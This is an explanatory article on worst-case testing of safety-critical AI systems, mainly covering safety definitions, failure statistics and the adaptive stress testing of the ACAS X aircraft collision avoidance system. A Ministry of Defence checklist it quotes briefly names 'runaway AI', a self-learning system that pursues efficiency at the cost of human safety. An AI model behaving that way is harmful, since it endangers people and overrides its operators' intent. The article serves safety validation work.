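# Worst-case testing and safety mechanisms for AI systems that can harm people, property or the environment

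## What a worst-case test of an AI system is

A worst-case test puts an AI system in conditions chosen because they could lead to serious harm, and records what the system and its protections do. The system may steer a car, run a cooling plant or answer questions about chemistry. Harm here means death, injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. In most AI testing, by contrast, a developer runs the system on examples of ordinary use and reports an average score. A system can score very well on average and still kill someone in a situation that appeared twice in a million examples, or not at all.

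### The definition of "safe"

The usual starting point is the definition of safety in *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, numbered TS 5723. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. As reproduced in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the definition is that an AI system is safe if it does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House asked in July 2025 for references to misinformation, diversity policy and climate change to be removed, so the definition of safety will probably stay.

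Under this definition, a system that enters a dangerous state is unsafe, even if no one gets hurt. For example, a warehouse robot is unsafe if it misses a worker's foot by two centimetres because the worker happened to step back. This makes testing easier, because testers can look for near misses instead of waiting for injuries.

Without the words "under defined conditions", no system could qualify, because someone can always describe an earthquake, a saboteur or a run of coincidences that defeats a given machine. Engineers call the list of places, weather, users and tasks the operating conditions, or the "operational design domain" for self-driving cars. A tester can check a claim limited to such conditions, for example that a robot is safe indoors, on a dry floor, at up to six kilometres an hour, among trained adults. But whoever writes the conditions also decides what counts as safe. A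 manufacturer can get its robot to qualify by leaving out wet floors, and a warehouse that uses the robot then has no assurance that it is safe when the floor is wet.

Standards bodies set some limits on how narrow the list can be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, requires people who write safety standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, old people and people with disabilities. If workers predictably ride on the robot, "nobody rides on the robot" is not an acceptable condition. NIST goes a bit further and asks that a system limit potential harm to people even in a setting nobody expected.

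Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where "tolerable" depends on the current values of society. Unlike the NIST wording, this definition makes safety a matter of degree. The guide says that the public understands "safe" as protected from every hazard, and it recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by calling a "safety helmet" a "protective helmet".

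### From fault to harm

Much of the vocabulary for how computer systems go wrong comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), an attempt to record what several engineering communities already roughly agreed on. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

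The warehouse robot might find people with a camera, using a detector that its developers trained on pictures of people standing and walking, with hardly any of people kneeling. That gap in the training data is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a worker kneels to pick up a parcel, the fault becomes active, and the robot's internal map shows empty floor where the worker is, which is an error. The robot then keeps its speed when it should brake, which is a failure. A loaded robot is now heading for a person with too little distance left to stop. This is the hazard, a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Whether harm follows depends on whether the worker gets out of the way.

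(Guide 51 uses "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source of harm, so that the robot's weight would be a hazard even in the garage. Its term for a person's exposure to that weight is "hazardous situation". The narrower sense is handier for testing, because a tester can set up a state and see what happens next.)

The chain can stop at any step. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. For example, a laser scanner might add the kneeling worker back to the map, and the camera's mistake would then cause no harm. A tester who counts only injuries will therefore miss most of the faults.

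A hazard can also arise when every component meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the robot to start moving again five seconds after any stop, and it does so while somebody's hand is in the wheel. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a news report on a NIST workshop, likewise reports that a technically secure AI system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. Engineers therefore separate verification, which shows that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which uses evidence to show that it does its job in actual use.

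### Which worst case?

"Worst case" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about whether a test was realistic are often using different ones.

- The worst imaginable case is the most severe outcome anyone can think up. For the warehouse it might be every robot in the building running into the crowd at shift change.
- The worst credible case is the most severe outcome that has a plausible path to it. One robot with half a tonne on board crushes one kneeling worker.
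- The likeliest serious case is the bad outcome that will probably turn up first, here perhaps a broken ankle.

Which imaginable scenarios count as credible can change as people learn more about the system. The crowd scenario seems absurd if each robot runs its own software. But if the operator sends the same update to all the robots at the same time, there is a path to it, and an analyst should treat it as credible. Deciding whether a path is plausible takes judgement, and the sources offer no formula for it.

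When there are several credible cases, someone has to rank them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. Guide 51 does nearly the same but divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

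Suppose that each year a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

| | Single-death accident | Thousand-death accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The single-death accident is ten times worse in expected deaths, although the thousand-death accident is a thousand times more severe. Both calculations are correct, but a tester who ranks accidents by expected deaths would spend the test budget differently from one who ranks them by severity.

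Expected deaths is the natural measure for someone responsible for many plants. Across 10,000 of them, the single-death accident would kill about ten people a year, while the thousand-death accident would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening anywhere that year. But this comparison relies on the figure of 1 in 10 million, which nobody can have measured. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the thousand-death accident becomes the worse of the two. An estimate of a very rare event can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, whereas a chance of 1 in 1,000 can at least be estimated from accident records.

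NIST says organisations should give priority to the highest assessed risks, but where "catastrophic risks are present" they should safely stop development and deployment until those risks can be managed. In those cases, severity seems to override the calculation that multiplies likelihood by severity. Worst-case testing also tends to put severity first, since testers start from the severe outcomes and then assess how likely they are.

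### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario is a described sequence of conditions and events in which testers run the system. There are far too many possible scenarios to run them all, so most of the skill lies in choosing which ones to run. There are five main ways to choose.

Past accidents are the easiest source of worst-case scenarios to use. Each shows a proven path to harm, so nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched. But they happened to older systems, and a new system may fail in ways its predecessors could not. In expert hazard analysis, engineers who know the plant or vehicle try to find these new failures by going through its parts and controls and asking how each could contribute to a hazard.

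Testers can also work from the limits of the operating conditions. If the robot's maker allows loads up to 500 kilograms, slopes up to three degrees and light down to a certain level, the tester tries the heaviest load on the steepest slope in the dimmest light, then goes slightly past each limit to see whether the robot's performance declines gradually or suddenly. This method is systematic but covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. With a good simulator, a computer can search millions of variations for the ones that end badly.

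The last way is simulated misuse, commonly called red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system cause harm. It goes beyond Guide 51's foreseeable misuse because attackers deliberately look for unpredictable moves. Past frequencies are of little help in predicting attacks, because an attack that has never happened can happen daily once someone publishes the method.

Some tests under hard conditions measure robustness rather than safety. A robustness test checks whether a system can "maintain its level of performance" (the phrase is from the standard that NIST cites) when its inputs or surroundings change, by chance or by attack. A robot that drops parcels whenever the lights flicker fails such a test, even if nobody is in danger.

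An ethical test checks whether a system's behaviour is acceptable by moral or legal norms, such as those about fairness, people's rights and who bears the risk. A robot fleet that never injures anyone still fails this test if it films workers in the changing room.

Checklists tend to run these together. A good example is *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, an ethics card for project teams in the UK Ministry of Defence, made with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl. The full question on the card goes on to ask what is the worst thing that could happen, and the card has six kinds of answer:

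1. Adversarial attacks, such as inputs designed to fool an image recogniser.
2. Ethical failures, such as how an autonomous vehicle ranks human lives in a crash.
3. Data poisoning, which covers biased, corrupted or incomplete data.
4. Operational failures, such as a lost internet connection.
5. Human-AI interaction risks, such as a system that misreads what its operator wants.
6. Runaway AI, where a self-learning system pursues efficiency at the cost of human safety.

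Adversarial attacks and data poisoning are mainly matters for robustness and security testing, while ethical failures need an ethical test. Misread intentions and runaway optimisation are closest to safety in the strict sense. A lost connection is a robustness problem if it only slows the system down, but a safety problem if the stop command travelled over that connection. None of the six headings is a type of harm, so a team that has covered them all may still not know who could get hurt or how badly. The opening question also leaves out systems that work as intended and still do damage.

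The card's disclaimer presents it as a way to start discussion, not a replacement for a risk assessment, so perhaps this is asking too much of it. The card also makes the good point that a wrong recommendation from a trusted system to a strategic decision-maker could have a far greater ethical impact than any single action by a lethal autonomous weapon, even though people assume such weapons must be at the far end of the severity scale. The severity of the worst case therefore depends on what people do with the output.

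### What the protections do, and how they fail

A safety mechanism is any part of a system or its operation meant to prevent, detect, limit or stop harm. Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first, safety mechanisms such as guards and protective devices second, and instructions for the user last. Inherently safe design removes or reduces the hazard. For example, a robot too light to break a bone needs no person detector. ISO/IEC give this order because experience has shown that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", and users may not follow instructions.

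It helps to sort safety mechanisms by what they do. Any of them can fail by not acting when needed or by acting when it should not.

| What it does | Example | Not acting when needed | Acting when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents | A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot | Lets a request for a poison recipe through | Blocks a nurse's question about an overdose |
| Detects | A monitor that raises an alarm when a person is close | Misses the kneeling worker | Sounds so often that staff switch it off |
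| Falls back | A simpler controller that takes over when a sensor dies | Leaves the main controller running on bad data | Takes over from a healthy controller in mid-manoeuvre |
| Contains | A fence, or a network with no route to the internet | Leaves a gap | Keeps rescuers out |
| Stops | An emergency stop | Does not trip | Halts a vehicle on a level crossing |

Designers and regulators understandably tend to worry about a safety mechanism failing to act. ISO/IEC also warn standard-writers that a measure against one risk must not create another intolerable risk, which stopping in the wrong place can do. Reducing failures to act usually increases unnecessary stops, and vice versa. For example, a more sensitive person detector misses fewer people but causes more stops for cardboard boxes.

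They also need different tests. Testers have to stage the dangerous situation repeatedly to find missed activations, and run the system for a long time in ordinary conditions to find false ones. Suppose a robot meets a real emergency once in 100,000 hours and its emergency stop trips falsely once in 1,000 hours. On average, there would be 100 false stops for every real emergency, and testing only with staged emergencies would not detect any of them.

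NIST recommends monitoring AI systems in real time and being able to shut down, modify or have a human intervene in a system that deviates from its expected behaviour. Participants in the workshop that MeriTalk reported on warned that failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, may unfold faster than people can react. A shutdown mechanism that depends on someone noticing the failure in time may therefore not work.

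Designers often combine several safety mechanisms. If a detector and an emergency stop each fail on 1 occasion in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on 1 occasion in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails on 1 occasion in 10,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables several protections, or several machines, at once. Even repeated tests of each mechanism on its own cannot reveal it.

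### How much a clean record proves

If a system completes many trials without causing harm, there is a simple way to work out how much that proves.

Let p be the unknown chance of a failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so the highest value left standing solves

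(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5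 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the rule of three, that record only rules out death rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

If the cars do sometimes kill people, testers need even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years. Injury rates are much easier to compare, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury are enough. Road testing is therefore practical for measuring common harms but not rare and severe ones, and it becomes less practical as the system gets safer.

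The calculation also makes testing look easier than it is. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member read off the RAND graph that about a million miles would be enough for crashes of all kinds, or 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced. A million miles on sunny suburban streets is evidence only about driving in those conditions. Software updates raise a similar problem, because miles that the old version drove may not count for the new one.

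A contributor to the same list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage, when nobody would put a car on the road without strong prior reasons to trust it. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to those reasons.

That can make a large difference. Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that a car will almost never kill anyone, and leave 10% for the possibility that it kills at ten times the human rate. If it did kill at that rate, it would have only about an 11% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, so after those miles the engineers' doubt falls from 10% to a little over 1%. If the 10% is instead for the possibility that the car kills at twice the human rate, the same miles only reduce it to about 7%. The engineers also need a basis for their initial 90% confidence. The same contributor still finds the simple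 calculation useful as a check on overconfidence, because it shows what the evidence would support even if nothing ever changed.

Much of that prior confidence has to come from worst-case tests, which avoid the arithmetic problem by measuring something narrower. Testers create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it, and count how often the protection works. Suppose a hazard arises once in 10 million miles and the emergency brake has handled all 3,000 staged versions of it. By the rule of three, the brake fails at most about 1 time in 1,000, so harm by this route should occur less than once in 10 billion miles, a rate no road test could show.

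The result can be wrong if testers misjudge how often the hazard arises or if the staged versions don't resemble the real ones. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. The 3,000 runs also cover only this one hazard, so any route to harm that nobody listed remains untested.

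## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

A computer can look for routes to harm that nobody has listed by running a simulator many thousands of times and steering the search towards runs that end badly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) with prototypes of ACAS X, a system for airliners that detects aircraft on a dangerous course and advises the pilots to climb, descend or hold level. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large aircraft worldwide must carry.

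They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. This is a hazard but not yet a harm, because the aircraft may still miss each other.

### A computed table instead of written rules

Two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, together killed 226 people and led Congress to make the collision avoidance system TCAS compulsory. TCAS follows a set of rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then, and raises an alert if both the time and the distance are short. It then compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks whichever gives more separation. Over the years engineers added many exceptions and settings to these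 steps. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, engineers by then no longer knew the reasons for some of the rules.

The rules also assumed that pilots would follow TCAS's advice. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb obeyed an air traffic controller instead and also descended. Reversing the advice to the other aircraft would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed the rules to deal with that particular situation.

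*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X works without such rules. The system's designers wrote down how aircraft and pilots are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer work out the best advice for every situation.

Each combination of positions and velocities is called a state, and there can be as many as 10 million of them. For every state and every possible advisory, a model gives the chance of each state that could come next. A near mid-air collision has a large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and there are extra costs for reversing an earlier advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards. One step earlier, the expected cost of advisory a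 in state s is

c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c(a) is the cost of the advisory, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the cost the computer has already calculated for s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer stores the advisory with the lowest total cost for s, records that total as V(s), and moves back another step. This procedure, called dynamic programming, takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state from its sensors once a second and looks up the advisory for that state in the table.

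Some entries in the table surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it is not yet clear which will end up higher, so it can be best to delay the alert for a moment, which TCAS does not do.

The table is optimal or nearly optimal for the model and costs that people supplied, but it may still be unsafe in real traffic. It has too many entries for anyone to check by reading them.

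### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to test such a table is to draw encounters at random from a model of air traffic, simulate them, and count the near-collisions. Suppose each run has a chance p of ending in one. In n independent runs there will be about np near-collisions, and that count will typically be off by about √(np). Dividing the error by the count gives the relative error:

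√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

For an error of 10%, np has to be 100, so the testers must see about 100 near-collisions. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. Even the first near-collision takes about a million runs on average. The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) make the same point about rare failures in general.

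Developers can still run a lot of random simulation. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, the versions of ACAS X for airliners, drones and helicopters have been through billions of simulated flight hours. Random simulation is a good way to measure an overall rate, but it is poor at finding an unusual chain of events because nearly all of the computing goes to uneventful flights.

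### How the search works

Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to choose the disturbances, the chance events in a simulation, instead of drawing them at random. Lee and colleagues built a simulator containing the aircraft, their sensors, the ACAS X software and the pilots. It runs for at most 50 one-second steps, and the search program chooses the disturbances at each step. In these experiments the disturbances were how the pilots sped up, turned, climbed or descended when they were not following an advisory. A statistical model of American air traffic, which Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records, gave the probability of each manoeuvre.

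The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the testers treated the whole simulator as a black box. The search program influenced the aircraft only indirectly, by choosing a seed at each step, a number that determines what the simulator's random number generator produces. The same seeds in the same order always give the same encounter, so the program could return to any earlier point by replaying them. The simulator returned only how likely the last step was, whether a near-collision had happened, and how close the aircraft had come.

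From these reports the search program computed a score with three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ended in a near-collision;
- a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if it did not;
- for every step before the end, the logarithm of that step's probability.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the third part measures how likely the whole path was. The distance penalty guides the search toward near-collisions. Without it, a run that missed by 600 feet would look no better than one that missed by three miles, and the program could find its first near-collision only by luck.

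Suppose the bonus is zero and the program has tried four paths:

| Path | Log of its probability | How it ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft fly straight on | −10 | 3,000 feet apart | −3,010 |
| One makes a gentle turn | −14 | 600 feet apart | −614 |
| One turns while the other pilot is still reacting | −30 | Near-collision | −30 |
| One dives steeply at the other | −60 | Direct hit | −60 |

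Both near-collisions score higher than both misses. Of the two near-collisions, the turn scores higher because it is about ten trillion times likelier than the dive, and ending in a direct hit does not raise the dive's score. Once the program has found a failure, it uses the rest of the search to look for a likelier one.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "falsification" for a search that accepts any failure. Many falsification programs look for the most extreme violation they can reach. But in traffic, a search can nearly always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid the crash. A list of such crashes would not help an engineer much. A likely failure is more useful because the system may actually meet it.

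Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. This limit applies only to individual paths. The total risk can be higher, because many unlikely paths can add up to a greater probability than the most likely one. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure.

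To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of the moves tried so far and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow moves already in the tree. At each point take the move with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / m), where Q is the average score of the runs that took the move, m is how often the program has tried it, N is how often the program has been at this point, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the program has neglected.
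2. Add new moves slowly. There are far too many possible seeds to try, so the program adds one only while the number tried at a point is below 0.5 × N^0.85. After 100 visits that allows about 25 seeds.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Use the score to update the averages along the path, and keep the path if it is the best so far.

Lee and colleagues gave the tree search and random simulation the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried.

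### What the search found

For encounters between two aircraft, the search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions drawn from the traffic model and found a near-collision from 18 of them. For encounters between three aircraft, it ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions and found a near-collision from 25.

The useful result of these tests is the list of ways in which ACAS X failed. The figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the search program then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make failure more likely. In the three-aircraft tests, all three started on a circle and headed for its centre, which real traffic hardly ever does.

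Most of the two-aircraft failures needed several things to go wrong together. In one, the first pilot received an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed from below towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot again took time to react, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover. In other cases, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before passing it. Lee and colleagues considered these cases extremely rare in real flying.

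The most important three-aircraft failure came from how the systems coordinate. When ACAS X issues an advisory, it sends a message to the other aircraft so that the two don't both climb or both descend. These messages go between pairs, so with three aircraft, one may receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other. Normally it then holds level while the others go above and below it. But the search found encounters in which all three aircraft received contradictory messages. All three then got the same advice, followed it correctly, and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

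Each pair of aircraft coordinated as designed, but the design could not handle this arrangement of three, and the failure did not depend on bad flying. The ACAS X team already knew that pairwise messages could cause it, and both they and the TCAS team were working on a fix. The search reached this known problem without being directed to it, which is some evidence that it can find real design faults.

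### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. To look for such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. The score rewarded a near-collision in the ACAS X simulator and penalised one in the TCAS simulator. They call this differential stress testing. They then swapped the systems and searched again, using 2,700 starting encounters each time and keeping the 10 best paths from each.

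The search for failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided found 28 paths to a near-collision, from 10 starting encounters. The reverse search found 39 paths from 22 starting encounters. Lee and colleagues take the 39% difference in paths as reassuring. The starting encounters are probably the better count, because paths from the same start tend to be similar. But they support ACAS X only weakly, since a split as uneven as 22 to 10 would come up by chance about one time in twenty if the two systems were equally prone to such failures.

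Large random simulations give firmer evidence. Lee and colleagues reproduce the FAA's figures for the chance of a near-collision per simulated encounter:

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | With TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the American traffic model) | 5,956,128 | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
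| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 in 10,000 | 187 in 10,000 | 54% |

ACAS X was therefore 17% to 54% less risky, depending on the set of encounters. The 54% comes from the smallest set, in which near-collisions were about a hundred times more common than in the others. 20% is probably the better estimate for ordinary American traffic.

### Fewer alerts, later alerts

ACAS X also halved alerts, from 252,656 to 121,267 in one set of 293,101 encounters. This matters because most TCAS alerts are unnecessary. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that about half of the advisories recorded in the United States came from aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet above or below each other in clear weather. They expected TCAS to alert too often to be useful if traffic increased.

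The costs in the optimisation decide how many alerts to accept. Suppose an alert costs 1 and a near-collision costs 10,000. If the chance of a near-collision is p₀ without an alert and p₁ with one, alerting is cheaper when

1 + 10,000 × p₁ < 10,000 × p₀

that is, when the alert lowers the chance by more than 1 in 10,000. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 2, it has to lower the chance by more than 2 in 10,000, and ACAS X will stay silent in some encounters where it would have alerted before. There is no correct figure for these costs. The ACAS X team adjusted the system over six rounds of simulation, comparing the results each time with TCAS and with what pilots and controllers would accept.

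Differential testing showed that ACAS X reduces alerts at the risk of alerting too late. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough to keep the aircraft apart, but ACAS X alerted when there was no time left to level off.

In another encounter, ACAS X caused the near-collision. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, they passed without a near-collision. With ACAS X, both pilots were advised to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the advice could take effect. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought them back together. TCAS had similar trouble in other encounters, where the pilots' delayed reactions no longer matched its advice and the aircraft crossed in altitude three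 times.

Designers could make ACAS X alert earlier in all such cases, but pilots would then get more alerts in the far more common encounters where nothing is wrong. To judge whether earlier alerts are worthwhile, designers need to estimate how often the dangerous encounters happen, and that estimate again depends on the traffic model.

### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only failures that can happen in the simulator. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The Überlingen collision, the most famous failure of TCAS, could not have happened there because it was caused by a pilot who kept disobeying his advisories.

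Other simplifications made ACAS X look worse. The real system warns pilots of nearby traffic before it advises a manoeuvre, which makes them less likely to climb suddenly into another aircraft. The simulator had no such warnings, so the sudden manoeuvres that the search found are even rarer in reality than in the model.

The search results depend on the traffic model's probabilities as much as on the simulated physics. If the model makes steep turns too rare, the search program will pass over failures that involve them, and the failure it identifies as likeliest may not be the likeliest in real flight. Lincoln Laboratory built the traffic model and also pioneered ACAS X, so the same misconception about how pilots fly could have affected both the system and its test. The designers reduced this risk somewhat by also replaying radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters.

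ACAS X's designers left aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways out of its model, because such landings are dangerous only when someone makes a mistake. As a result, the 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS in simulations of these landings.

A search that finds nothing also proves very little. In the two-aircraft tests, 82 of the 100 searches ended without a near-collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the program had missed one. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can converge locally, refining one fairly good path without ever trying a very different, better one. The rule of three, which bounds the failure rate after a clean record, does not apply because it requires independent random runs, and the search program chose these runs. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, it is still an open question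 how sure one can be of a system's safety after a search finds no failure.

### Estimating the risk, or proving there is none

Importance sampling estimates the total chance of failure, which regulators usually want to know and adaptive stress testing doesn't provide. Testers draw disturbances from a distribution q that makes failures common, then weight each failure to correct for this. If p(x) is the real probability of path x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

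Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and testers find a distribution that makes every failure more likely by the same factor, so that half the runs fail. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000002. A hundred runs will give about 50 failures, and the estimate will be 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Random simulation needs 100 million runs for the same precision.

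In real cases, testers have to find a good q without knowing where all the failures are. If q almost never produces a particular kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the results will show it. A search can help by finding failures for q to cover. Importance sampling uses the same probabilities p(x) as adaptive stress testing, so a wrong traffic model makes both unreliable.

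Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, at least in a mathematical model. Engineers first write the requirement in a formal language. Corso and colleagues give the one for near mid-air collisions as

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

which means that at all times it is not the case that the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and the vertical distance below 100. A program then tries to show that this holds on every path the model allows. In model checking, the program goes through all the states. In theorem proving, it looks for a mathematical proof, and if it finds none, the question stays open.

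Lee and colleagues list several attempts to verify ACAS X in these ways. A program that has to cover every possibility can handle only a fairly simple model, so researchers have simplified the aircraft and pilots or verified only part of the system. Similarly, Corso and colleagues note that formal methods can prove properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

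Engineers can therefore prove properties of a simplified system or search a more realistic one for failures. For ACAS X they did both, and also used random simulation and replayed radar data. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues' results were part of the case for certifying it.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings these methods together. It covers falsification, failure probability, formal methods and the monitoring of systems while they run, and is due out as an e-book in November 2026. A talk at JuliaCon 2025, a conference on the Julia programming language, applied methods from the book to a two-aircraft collision avoidance problem.

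### The same search for cars and language models

Much of the recent work is on self-driving cars. Road traffic has even more unavoidable crashes than air traffic, and researchers also exclude them by keeping only the scenes in which a good driver could have escaped. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), researchers used language models to draft formal descriptions of dangerous situations, then tested two published planners, programs that choose a car's path, on the avoidable ones. In one group of scenes, the planner had to brake once another car's dangerous move became visible. Flow Planner failed in 58% of these scenes, compared with 9% of the comparison scenes, and Diffusion Planner failed in 15%, compared with 2%. Every failure in that group was a collision with the braking car for which the planner was at fault,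 so engineers have a specific problem to fix.

A planner's record in ordinary driving may be a poor guide to how it performs when another car cuts in and brakes. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compared two planners on 25 such scenes. The planner that did better in normal driving lost more of its performance. This is a warning rather than a general finding, because the comparison used only 25 selected scenes.

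Lee and colleagues fixed the starting positions before each search, and they doubted that aircraft could ever reach one of the starts that led to a failure. For cars, *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) generates the dangerous starting scene instead of the other drivers' behaviour. That could reveal hazards that a search from ordinary starting positions would miss, but testers then have to judge how likely each start is.

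Developers can also train a planner on the failures they find. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) first examined why a planner called DiffusionDrive crashed in simulation. In 95.9% of its collisions, it had planned badly despite reliable detection. The researchers then generated scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses. Training two planners further on only 50 such scenes each roughly halved their collision rates on a separate test. The separate test is essential because success on the training scenes is no evidence of how a planner will handle new ones.

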